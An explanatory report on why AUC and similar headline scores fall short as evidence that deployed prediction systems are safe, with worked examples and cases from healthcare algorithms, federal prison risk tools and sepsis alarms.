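# AUC and Other Headline Scores as Evidence of Safety in Deployed AI Systems

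## What AUC measures and what a claim of safety needs

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, measures how well a system's scores separate two kinds of case. Hospitals use such systems to spot patients who may be developing a dangerous infection, prison authorities to estimate who will be rearrested after release, and AI companies to screen messages to their language models for attempted misuse. A case is "positive" if it involves the event of interest, such as infection, rearrest or misuse, and "negative" otherwise. AUC ranges from 0 to 1. An AUC of 1 means that every positive case scores higher than every negative case, and an AUC of 0.5 means that the scores separate the two groups no better than random numbers would.

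People who build, buy or defend AI systems often quote AUC as proof that a system is good enough to use. *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick et al., 2023) describes US government agencies doing this in criminal justice, child welfare and education, with conflicting views of which values count as good. It also cites a 2021 report in which HireVue, a company that sells hiring software, said that a model with an AUC above 0.60 distinguishes two classes "fairly well". The easiest way to judge such claims is to calculate an AUC by hand from a few cases.

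### Alarms and outcomes

In a hypothetical example, a system scores seven patients for infection. The three who are infected score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the four who are not score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The scores lead to no action until someone chooses a threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm. With a threshold of 0.65, it raises an alarm for the patients who scored 0.9 and 0.7, and only the first is infected.

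| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1 (true positive) | 1 (false positive) | 2 |
| No alarm | 2 (false negatives) | 3 (true negatives) | 5 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Four quantities can be calculated from this table. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases the system flags, here one in three. Machine learning papers call it recall or the true positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases the system flags, here one in four. Medical papers usually give its complement, specificity, which is three in four. Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that are correct, here one in two. The base rate is the share of all cases that are positive, here three in seven.

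Accuracy, a more familiar measure, is the share of all cases that the system gets right, here four in seven. It can mislead when a disease is rare. *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* (Metz, 2006) gives the example of a disease that affects 1% of the people in a screening programme. A system that declares everyone healthy is 99% accurate but detects none of the people with the disease. Accuracy also counts missed cases and false alarms together, although the two usually have very different consequences for the patient. Sensitivity and the false positive rate reflect them separately.

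### Moving the threshold

Those two rates still describe a single setting. A lower threshold catches more infections and also disturbs more healthy patients. Start with the threshold so high that no alarm sounds, then lower it past one patient at a time:

| Threshold | Score of the patient newly flagged | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.9 (infected) | 1/3 | 0 |
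| 0.65 | 0.7 (not infected) | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.55 | 0.6 (infected) | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.45 | 0.5 (not infected) | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.35 | 0.4 (infected) | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 (not infected) | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0.10 | 0.2 (not infected) | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots these points, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis. The curve rises by 1/3 each time the threshold passes an infected patient and moves right by 1/4 each time it passes an uninfected one. The area under the curve therefore consists of four columns, each 1/4 wide, with heights of 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 1, for a total area of 0.75.

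Counting pairs of patients gives the same number. Each column belongs to one uninfected patient, and its height is the share of infected patients who scored higher. Adding up the columns therefore amounts to comparing every infected patient with every uninfected one, which makes 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The infected patient at 0.9 outscores all four uninfected patients, the one at 0.6 outscores three, and the one at 0.4 outscores two. That gives 9 correctly ordered pairs out of 12, or 0.75.

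This is the ranking interpretation: AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, set out the counting rule for a test with $n_P$ positive cases, scored $p_i$, and $n_N$ negative cases, scored $q_j$:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_P\, n_N}\sum_{i=1}^{n_P}\sum_{j=1}^{n_N} S(p_i, q_j)$$

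Here $S$ is 1 if the positive case has the higher score, ½ if the two scores tie, and 0 otherwise. In the worked example, a human reader rather than a machine graded brain scans from 109 patients on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Of these patients, 58 were normal and 51 were not, which gives 2,958 pairs. Summing $S$ over these pairs gives 2,642, and dividing by the number of pairs gives an AUC of 0.893. The standard error was 0.032, so even with more than a hundred patients the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.83 to 0.96. A headline AUC reported without an interval omits this uncertainty, which people need to know to interpret the score.

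AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves it unchanged, as Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues point out, even though a patient's stated risk falls from 80% to 40%. A higher AUC also need not mean more correct decisions. In another of their examples, two classifiers score the same ten cases, five positive and five negative, and each flags the five it scores highest. The first has an AUC of 0.84 and classifies six cases correctly. The second has an AUC of only 0.64 but classifies eight correctly. It gives one positive case the lowest score and one negative case the highest, which puts nine of the 25 positive-negative pairs in the wrong order but causes only two wrong decisions.

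Metz gives another interpretation of AUC, as sensitivity averaged over every possible false positive rate. A hospital runs its system at only one or a few settings, but the average includes settings no hospital would tolerate, such as one that raises an alarm for nine in ten healthy patients.

### From radar to machine learning

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve gets its name from radar. During the Second World War, engineers needed to describe how well a receiver and its operator could pick out aircraft from noise. An operator who reports every flicker will miss nothing but raise many false alarms, so the number of aircraft detected depends both on how well the operator distinguishes signal from noise and on how readily the operator reports a signal. The ROC curve separates these two factors, with its height reflecting the ability to distinguish and the operator's position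 along it reflecting the readiness to report. The psychologist John Swets borrowed the idea from radar experts to study human decisions and later helped bring it into medical diagnosis, according to the Association for Psychological Science's profile *John Swets*.

Swets and his colleague David Green also proved the link between area and ranking. In their experiments, an observer received two stimuli, one with only noise and one with noise plus a signal, and had to say which was which. The area under the curve equals the observer's chance of being right. Radiologists usually look at one image at a time and grade their suspicion, and Hanley and McNeil showed that computing the area from such grades is equivalent to pairing the images afterwards and comparing their grades. Radiologists were quickly adopting ROC curves at the time but mostly judged them by eye, and the radiology literature had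 no full account of what the area meant.

Machine learning researchers adopted AUC later, in the 1990s. Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, ran six learning algorithms on six medical data sets and recommended AUC over accuracy for evaluating an algorithm by a single number. According to Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, researchers in the following years began to champion AUC as simply the better measure and dropped much of the statistical testing that had accompanied earlier comparisons.

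AUC is appealing partly because it needs no threshold, and often nobody can supply one when the evaluation takes place. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) mention a screening tool meant for several clinics, each of which may need its own threshold, and a credit score meant for changing economic conditions. The developer has to choose a model before any of those thresholds exist. AUC also puts all the candidates on a single scale, which is necessary for ranking them. Metz accepts that ranking requires a single scale but warns that AUC can mislead when two ROC curves cross.

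AUC also doesn't depend on the base rate. Suppose that each of the four uninfected patients becomes ten patients with the same score. The base rate drops from 43% to 7% (3 in 43), but at a threshold of 0.65 sensitivity is still one in three and the false positive rate is still one in four. The infected patient now has the higher score in 90 of 120 pairs, so AUC is still 0.75. A researcher can therefore compare models on a test set with a far larger share of positive cases than in real life, which helps when positive cases are rare. In this example, however, precision falls from one in two to one in eleven.

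This stability depends on the scores within each group keeping the same distribution. In practice, when the base rate changes, the mix of patients often changes too. The height of the curve depends partly on the balance of early and advanced disease among the ill patients, as Metz notes, and advanced disease is generally easier to see. A system tested on severely ill patients at a specialist centre may well have a lower AUC in a general clinic, even with the same code.

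### What safety requires

AUC is a sensible first comparison for a developer who has five candidate models and hasn't yet chosen a threshold. But it doesn't measure safety, which here means acceptably low expected harm when particular people use a system on a particular population for a particular decision. Safety depends on all three. For example, the same infection score might be safe as a prompt for one more blood test but unsafe as a reason to send a patient home.

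Bradley, while recommending AUC, was open about the gap. What we generally want to minimise, on his account, is the cost of errors rather than their number:

$$\text{cost} = \text{false positives} \times C_{FP} + \text{false negatives} \times C_{FN}$$

where $C_{FP}$ and $C_{FN}$ are the costs of one error of each kind. He added that we rarely know these costs. The seven patients show how much depends on them. A threshold of 0.65 produces one false alarm and two missed infections, while a threshold of 0.35 produces two false alarms and no misses. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the total is 21 units of harm at the higher threshold and 2 at the lower. If the alarm triggers a dangerous treatment, so that a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, the totals are 12 and 20, and the higher threshold is the better one. The AUC is 0.75 throughout.

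Medicine has long had a framework for separating a test's performance from its effects. Metz describes six levels of efficacy drawn up by a committee of the US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements. ROC curves belong to the second level, diagnostic accuracy. The four higher levels cover the test's effects on doctors' thinking, their treatment of patients, patients' health, and society. These higher levels usually matter most but are almost always harder to measure. Results at a lower level can sometimes support an estimate at a higher one, but only with additional data and appropriate assumptions.

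For a deployed system, the additional material that AUC does not contain is the following:

- The right outcome: AUC compares scores with whatever labels the test data hold, and a billing code or an arrest record may be a poor stand-in for the event that people care about.
- A threshold, because harm comes from alarms and missed alarms, and neither exists until somebody sets one.
- The base rate in the place of use, which together with the threshold determines how many alarms are false.
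- The cost of each kind of error to the people who suffer it.
- Calibrated risks, meaning that of the cases given a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 turn out positive.
- The distribution of errors over people, since a tolerable average can coexist with a group that bears most of the misses.
- What users do with the output, because an alarm prevents harm only if someone notices it and can act on it in time.

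Several of these mattered in the case of PATTERN, a US Department of Justice tool that estimates how likely a person leaving federal prison is to be rearrested or returned to custody. Its risk categories affect which prisoners can earn credits towards earlier release. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues trace its official reports, which relied heavily on AUC to argue for the tool. The 2019 development report used AUC as its primary measure and called PATTERN "15% more predictive" than other tools because its AUCs were roughly 15% above their average. A rise from 0.68 to 0.78, for example, is about 15%, and it means ten more correctly ordered pairs in every hundred. How many more prisoners are placed in the right category depends on the cut points between categories, which the department has changed repeatedly, in part to reduce racial disparities. A 2020 report nonetheless called PATTERN racially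 neutral because its AUCs for different racial groups were nearly equal. The department has since acknowledged that AUC does not measure the accuracy of the high-risk label, though its later reports still use AUC to justify keeping the tool.

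## Choosing what the system predicts and which score it is judged by

An AUC compares scores with a label, so its meaning depends on what the label records. In the example of seven patients, the three with infections scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose the hospital keeps no reliable record of infections, and the developer uses a record of who received antibiotics instead. Doctors gave antibiotics to the three highest scorers, at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, so they treated one patient who had no infection and missed the infected patient at 0.4. All 12 pairs are in the right order when the label is antibiotic use, which gives an AUC of 1, but the AUC for infection is still 0.75. The AUC of 1 counts the missed patient's low score as correct, although that patient most needed an alarm.

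Antibiotics are a proxy label here, a recorded outcome that developers use in place of the one that matters. Proxies are hard to avoid. Developers of criminal risk tools use arrests because nobody keeps a full record of crimes, and the developers of one widely used sepsis warning system used billing codes. A system can still learn something useful from a proxy that differs from the true outcome only at random. But if the differences follow a pattern, the system can learn that pattern too, which raises its AUC against the proxy.

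### Health cost as a proxy for need

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this type to roughly 200 million people a year. Outside researchers rarely see how such a tool works, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, objective and scores, along with the patients' later health records.

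The data came from one large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, but not their race, to produce a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for consideration by the programme. The hospital asked the primary care doctors of those above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

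The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much their care would cost in the coming year. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, it cost $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked the scores only against costs would have found very little wrong.

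The researchers got a different result when they compared the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses is itself a proxy for health, since people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. But laboratory results also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

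The gap arises because, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers considered other possible causes, such as problems with transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and unequal treatment by doctors. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Even an algorithm that predicts these costs accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

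To estimate the effect on access, the researchers simulated swaps at the 97th percentile cutoff, replacing healthier White patients above it with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. People usually quote this figure, but the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no algorithm has in advance.

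A second experiment better shows what a developer could achieve. The team trained three new models on two thirds of the data, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label used for training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
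|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues describe the three models as performing similarly whichever outcome they are tested on. This slightly overstates how well the cost model did, since the model trained on chronic conditions captured about 40% more of those conditions. Still, the differences in predictive performance are small compared with the near doubling in the share of Black patients. A developer comparing overall performance could reasonably have picked any of the three.

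The algorithm's manufacturer, Optum, repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then worked with the company on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the data, the predictors or the training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

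Optum nonetheless called the conclusion "misleading", saying that cost was only one element in the choice of patients and that the doctor's expertise mattered most. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, reproduces the statement from a 2019 news report. The enrolment data are partial evidence against this defence, because they show that doctors corrected only a little of the disparity. The patients who joined the programme were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random from the same score bands. The share would have been 26.9% if doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health in each band.

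New York's regulators called on UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company, to stop using the algorithm or show that there was no problem with it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). In their letter, quoted in FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, they named the product as Impact Pro and called the discriminatory results unlawful "whether intentional or not".

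Later work on the same case suggests that changing the label is harder than it appears. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) re-analysed it, using high cost as a stand-in for having many chronic conditions, and counted how often the two disagreed. The error rates differed substantially between patients in the programme and those outside it. Patients in the programme may receive more care because they are supervised more closely, and so cost more even if they are no sicker. The programme may therefore affect the label that developers would use to train its next version.

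In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited the synthetic version of the data that the original team released. They converted the cost-based score into a prediction of chronic illness and found no detectable error overall. But the prediction was too low for the sickest patients, who accounted for about a third of the records, and too high for the rest. Black patients were over-represented in that third, and a gap between Black and White patients remained within it. Correcting the prediction for all very sick patients would therefore help, but it wouldn't necessarily close the gap.

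### How more data can make predictions worse

Predicting diagnoses can be as misleading as predicting medical bills. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that uses age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index to predict whether a doctor has diagnosed someone with diabetes. Its scores understate the risk of having diabetes for every group, especially Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. People who see doctors less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed.

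*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows why giving a model more information can make such problems worse. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer crimes there to build up the same record. Yet they are more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its prediction of arrests but shifts its prediction of crime in the wrong direction.

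They also give a formal condition. Let $Y$ be the true outcome, $Y'$ the proxy, $X$ the features already in the model and $Z$ a feature that the developer might add. Suppose that the best prediction of $Y'$ from $X$ and $Z$ is linear in $Z$ and differs from the prediction without it. Leaving $Z$ out then reduces the mean squared error on the true outcome if

$$\operatorname{sign} E[\operatorname{Cov}(Y, Z \mid X)] = -\operatorname{sign} E[\operatorname{Cov}(Y', Z \mid X)]$$

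Among people who are alike on the other features, $Z$ tends to rise with the label and fall with the outcome, or the reverse. In simulations, adding neighbourhood always reduced the error in predicting arrests, but it increased the error in predicting crime when the link between neighbourhood and crime was weak.

A developer can calculate the right-hand side from the data, but the left-hand side involves the outcome nobody recorded. Deciding whether to include a feature therefore requires an assumption about how the label came about, such as how police choose where to patrol. A developer who selects features by their AUC against arrests makes that assumption without stating it.

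### Who decides what counts as good

Even with the right label, someone must still choose the measure. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues argue that agencies often make this choice in the wrong order, because developers select a model by its AUC before they set the thresholds that divide people into risk categories. By the time officials or courts argue about the thresholds, they take the model for granted. In *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about the use of the COMPAS risk tool in sentencing, arguments about the tool's accuracy relied on AUC. The developers of COMPAS also relied heavily on AUC when they responded to reporting by the news organisation ProPublica about racial bias in the scores.

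Choosing a threshold takes a lot of judgement, as PATTERN, the federal prison tool, illustrates. Among men in its development data whom version 1.3 would have labelled high risk on the violence scale, only 35% were later rearrested or returned to custody. Whether 35% justifies the label is a policy question. A reader who saw only the AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 that officials reported for the original violence scale could not answer that question or tell that it needed answering.

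The same AUC can also accompany very different error rates, depending on the share of cases that are positive. About 45% of the people in PATTERN's sample were rearrested or returned to custody within three years, but only 15% were rearrested for suspected violence. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues calculate that, in a sample with 15% positive cases, an AUC of around 0.77 corresponds on average to an error rate of 7.5%. A tool with that error rate could still miss half of the people later rearrested for violence.

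Their calculation assumes that all patterns of error are equally likely, and it seems to underestimate PATTERN's error rate. If only 35% of the high-risk labels are correct, the tool makes more errors at that cut point than it would by labelling nobody high risk. This supports their wider argument that people cannot work out an error rate from an AUC.

Child welfare agencies have also used AUC to judge fairness. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners use a tool that estimates the chance that a child will be removed from home. Its developers reported an AUC of 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for other children, and concluded that it predicted outcomes slightly better for the second group. But an AUC within one group measures only how well the tool ranks members of that group against one another. If every Black child's score rose by ten points, both AUCs would stay the same, but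 more Black families would cross the threshold for an investigation. Equal AUCs also cannot show whether officials remove children from similar homes at different rates, because removal is the outcome the tool predicts.

### When 0.8 becomes a target

Researchers often label ranges of AUC with words such as "good" and "excellent". White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, quote three such scales from the medical literature. An AUC of 0.65 is "poor" on one and "acceptable" on another. The boundaries usually fall at round numbers and have no scientific basis, but they give researchers targets.

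To see whether researchers were aiming for round-number AUCs, the team downloaded the PubMed database in July 2022, examined more than 19 million abstracts, and extracted 306,888 AUC values from the 96,986 that reported any. A histogram of these values had too many just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and too few just below, with thousands of results affected. It would be fairly smooth if nobody cared about round numbers. The team had left out values with only one decimal place, so rounding to 0.8 doesn't explain the jump.

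The pattern remained when the team counted only the highest AUC in each abstract. It also appeared in *PLOS ONE*, which welcomes negative results and doesn't select papers for their impact. This suggests that authors are at least partly responsible, though some may simply not have submitted their weaker results. The histogram can't show which papers have inflated values, and nobody knows exactly what an honest distribution would look like. But the location of the jumps is hard to explain if the labels had no influence.

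White and colleagues list ways to push a model's score past a threshold. Researchers can remove cases that are hard to fit, try hundreds of combinations of predictors, or choose the random seed that splits the data most favourably. They can also change the outcome to a proxy, in which case pursuing a higher score leads directly to a worse label. Some researchers do these things in good faith because they consider them standard practice.

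The final score can be too high even if every step is honest. Suppose a team builds 20 models, each with a true AUC of 0.75, and tests them all on the same 130 positive and 130 negative cases. The standard error of each measured AUC is about 0.03. If the measurement errors were independent, there would be a 62% chance that at least one model reached 0.80, and the best of the 20 would score 0.81 on average. Models tested on the same cases tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the effect. With a correlation of 0.75 between their measurement errors, the best would average about 0.78. On new cases, that model would average 0.75.

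The usual protection is to choose the model on one set of cases and measure it once on another, but many teams don't do this. *Diabetic Foot Ulcer Classification Models Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Techniques* (2025), a systematic review, found that 51% of reported AUCs were at least 0.8. Most of the studies used the same database for training and testing, and the reviewers judged every study to be at high risk of bias. *Early warning of postoperative recurrence in trigeminal neuralgia* (2026), a review of models for a facial pain disorder, found AUCs from 0.726 to 0.991 in training data. There were fewer low values than expected, which suggests that weaker or smaller studies went unpublished or produced inflated results.

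### The case for a common score

Developers still shouldn't each choose their own measure, because they could report accuracy when positive cases are rare, or lower the threshold until sensitivity looks impressive. In the infection example, a threshold of 0.35 gives a sensitivity of 100%, and a reader who doesn't see the false positive rate might think the system was perfect. AUC prevents developers from picking a flattering threshold. It also lets buyers compare models whose developers made different assumptions about how serious each type of error is. White and colleagues did not study other measures, but they suspect that sensitivity and specificity may have similar problems, so if AUC were abandoned, developers might just aim for target values on other measures.

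This is a good argument for a common measure, provided that the models face the same cases and the same label. The claim that PATTERN was "15% more predictive" than other tools didn't meet this condition, because it compared PATTERN's results with AUCs that others had reported for their own tools. The shared label also has to be the right one. Obermeyer and colleagues mention that the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used healthcare algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Buyers could compare all ten, but a high rank told them little about how well an algorithm would find the sickest patients.

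### Fixing the measures before the test

The order of decisions matters because a developer who has seen the results knows which label and measure make the system look best. The care-management programme shows how to work through these decisions before seeing any results.

The choice of what to predict starts with the decision the system will inform. Suppose a hospital has places in a programme for about 3% of its patients and wants to know whom to invite. The main harm is that someone who would have benefited goes without help and becomes seriously ill. The outcome to predict is therefore how much each patient would benefit from the programme. Health systems usually predict need instead, assuming that the neediest patients benefit most. The developer should write that assumption down, because need is already a substitute for benefit.

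The next task is to list the ways in which the available label differs from the outcome. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) brings together several problems that researchers have identified, and they work well as questions:

- Does the record measure the outcome badly, and worse for some people than for others? Cost does, because equally ill people receive different amounts of care.
- Is the outcome missing for some people because of an earlier decision? A court can't observe whether someone in jail would have committed a crime if released.
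- Did an earlier intervention change the outcome? Enrolment may raise costs, and a successful programme may prevent the very illness that the model predicts.
- Do the people making the decision care about something that the label omits? A doctor may consider whether a patient has anyone to help at home.

Developers can then test the most worrying differences on a small sample with better information, such as laboratory results. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested AEquity, a method for comparing candidate labels, on 1,024 records from the health-cost data, about 3% of the total. Its results suggest that developers can spot a distorted label and choose a better one before they collect a full data set, though they still need a plausible alternative to compare it with. Standard reliability checks won't necessarily reveal a distorted label.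 *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) points out that cost would have passed them because hospitals measure it well.

The developer should set the measures only after that, in a dated document that others can read. For the care programme, the main measure might be the share of serious illness found among the top 3% of patients, with its confidence interval and separate results for Black and White patients. AUC could remain a secondary measure for comparing candidate models. The document should also state the label, the test data, how many models the team will compare and what result would be too poor to proceed. It should give a reason for each measure; some developers will need these reasons for legal purposes anyway.

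White and colleagues recommend published protocols and registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan before the results exist. They note that few researchers use registered reports and that some change their analysis despite having a protocol. A buyer should therefore ask for the original plan as well as the results, and check that the outcome and the main measure are the same in both.

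## Setting the alarm threshold when the event is rare

Once a developer has fixed the label and the measures, someone has to choose the threshold, and the options can be very different for two models with the same AUC. In a hypothetical comparison, model A's ROC curve rises vertically from (0, 0) to (0, 0.6), then runs in a straight line to (1, 1). Model B's curve runs in a straight line from (0, 0) to (0.4, 1), then along the top to (1, 1). A's AUC is 0.80 because the sloping part of its curve spans the full width of 1 and has an average height of 0.80. B's AUC is also 0.80, the sum of a triangle of area 0.20 and a rectangle of area 0.60.

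The models make different mistakes. Model A scores 60% of the positive cases above every negative case but scores the other 40% no differently from the negatives. Model B scores 60% of the negative cases below every positive case but scores the other 40% no differently from the positives. Suppose each model screens 10,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have, a base rate of 1%.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Cases A catches | Cases B catches | Precision of A | Precision of B |
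|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 0 | 100% | no alarms |
| 1% | 99 | 60.4 | 2.5 | 38% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 990 | 64 | 25 | 6.1% | 2.5% |
| 40% | 3,960 | 76 | 100 | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 9,900 | 100 | 100 | 1% | 1% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, A catches 60.4% of the cases and B catches 2.5%, and each raises 99 false alarms. But B can catch every case at a false positive rate of 40%, while A can do that only by flagging everyone. The two curves cross at a false positive rate of about 29%, and above that point B catches more cases than A.

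As with the seven patients, which model is safer depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. A misses 40 cases if its threshold is set high enough to avoid all false alarms. B can avoid all misses but then raises 3,960 false alarms, so it does less harm than A if a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Calculating precision from the ROC curve

The precision figures in the table follow from three quantities: sensitivity, the false positive rate and the base rate. Call the base rate $\pi$ and the number of people $N$. There are $N\pi$ positive cases, and the system correctly flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity. There are $N(1-\pi)$ negative cases, and it wrongly flags a share of them equal to its false positive rate (FPR). Precision is the number of correct alarms divided by all alarms, and $N$ cancels:

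$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + \text{FPR} \times (1-\pi)}$$

The same relationship is easier to use as odds:

$$\frac{\text{correct alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\text{FPR}}$$

At a base rate of 1%, 99 people don't have the disease for every one who does, so for half of the alarms to be correct, sensitivity must be 99 times the false positive rate. A system that catches 80% of cases can flag no more than 0.8% of the people who don't have the disease. If only one person in 1,000 has the disease, the limit falls to 0.08%.

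An alarm's precision depends heavily on the base rate. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* tested a model with an AUC of 0.80 that predicts which neurological intensive care patients will die in hospital. On patients from other hospitals, it had a sensitivity of 72.8%, a false positive rate of 26.1% and a precision of 30.3%, so about seven in ten of the patients it flagged survived. The paper warns against using the alarm on its own to decide whether to limit treatment. Putting these three figures into the formula gives a death rate of 13% or 14%. If only 1% of the patients had died, the same sensitivity and false positive rate would have given a precision below 3%.

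### How Sepsis Watch can have a high AUC and low precision

Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is a common target for hospital alarms. Duke Health developed a machine learning model called Sepsis Watch to detect it early. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the model at Summa Health, a community health system that had not helped build it. The data covered 205,005 emergency department encounters with 101,584 patients in 2020 and 2021. Across four sites, the AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, but the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.177 to 0.252.

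The precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity (also called recall) as the threshold moves. The area under it is the average precision over all levels of sensitivity. Random scores give an area equal to the base rate, whereas their AUC is 0.5. For an event that affects one patient in a hundred, random scores would give 0.01, so an area of 0.2 is far better than chance.

The gap between the two areas arises because the false positive rate divides false alarms by the number of healthy patients, which is very large when the disease is rare. Precision compares the same false alarms with the small number of correct ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUC of 0.93. With 10,000 patients and a base rate of 1%, the person choosing the threshold has options such as these:

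| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 20 | 17 | 54% |
| 50% | 1.8% | 50 | 183 | 21% |
| 80% | 10.7% | 80 | 1,054 | 7% |
| 95% | 32.9% | 95 | 3,259 | 3% |

The precision-recall area in this example is about 0.30. Sepsis Watch's figures are somewhat lower, but a lower base rate or a slightly different curve would be enough to explain the difference. The area is an average that includes the high precision at the top of the table, where the system misses most cases, so a hospital that wants to catch 80% of cases would find its alarms correct far less than 30% of the time.

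Valan and colleagues conclude that the model performs strongly and works well in different settings. The AUCs support that as a claim about ranking patients, but they don't show how many alarms nurses at Summa would receive. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that an updated version of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model also combines a fairly high AUC with low precision and many alerts.

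The precision-recall area depends on the base rate, so it can change when a model moves to a new hospital even if the model ranks patients just as well there. *Diagnostic stewardship for blood cultures in the emergency department* tested a model that predicts whether a blood culture will grow bacteria. At a regional Dutch hospital, the model had an AUC of 0.76 and a precision-recall area of 0.33. At a large American teaching hospital, the AUC was nearly the same, at 0.75, but the precision-recall area was 0.19. A lower share of positive cultures at the American hospital would produce this pattern. Someone who saw only the precision-recall area might conclude that the model had stopped working there.

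### The dispute over what AUC averages

Hand (2009) argued in *Measuring classifier performance* that AUC has a much more serious fault than being potentially misleading when ROC curves cross. In his view, it weights missed events against false alarms differently for each model, even when the models do the same job.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, set out the argument with a loss function. Let $c$ be the cost of a false alarm and $1-c$ the cost of a miss, so that $c = 0.01$ means a miss is 99 times as bad. At threshold $t$, the average loss per person is

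$$L(c;t) = c\,(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}(t) + (1-c)\,\pi\,\bigl(1-\text{sensitivity}(t)\bigr)$$

For any value of $c$, a sensible user picks the threshold with the smallest loss. Since people rarely know $c$ exactly, a developer can average that smallest loss over a range of plausible values, giving more weight to the more likely ones. AUC is equivalent to such an average, but its weights come from the model's scores. Each threshold is the best one for some value of $c$, and that value gets a weight equal to the share of people who score at that threshold.

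Models A and B show how different the weights can be. A picks out 60 people who are certainly ill and can't tell the other 9,940 apart, of whom 40 are ill and 9,900 are not. Flagging this large group is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 247.5 times as bad as a false alarm (9,900 divided by 40), and A's AUC puts 99.4% of its weight on that ratio. B leaves 4,060 people whom it can't tell apart, 100 ill and 3,960 not, so its AUC puts 40.6% of its weight on a ratio of 39.6 and the rest on the case where false alarms do no harm. Hand objects to weights that vary with the model because the harm from a missed illness doesn't depend on which software the hospital bought.

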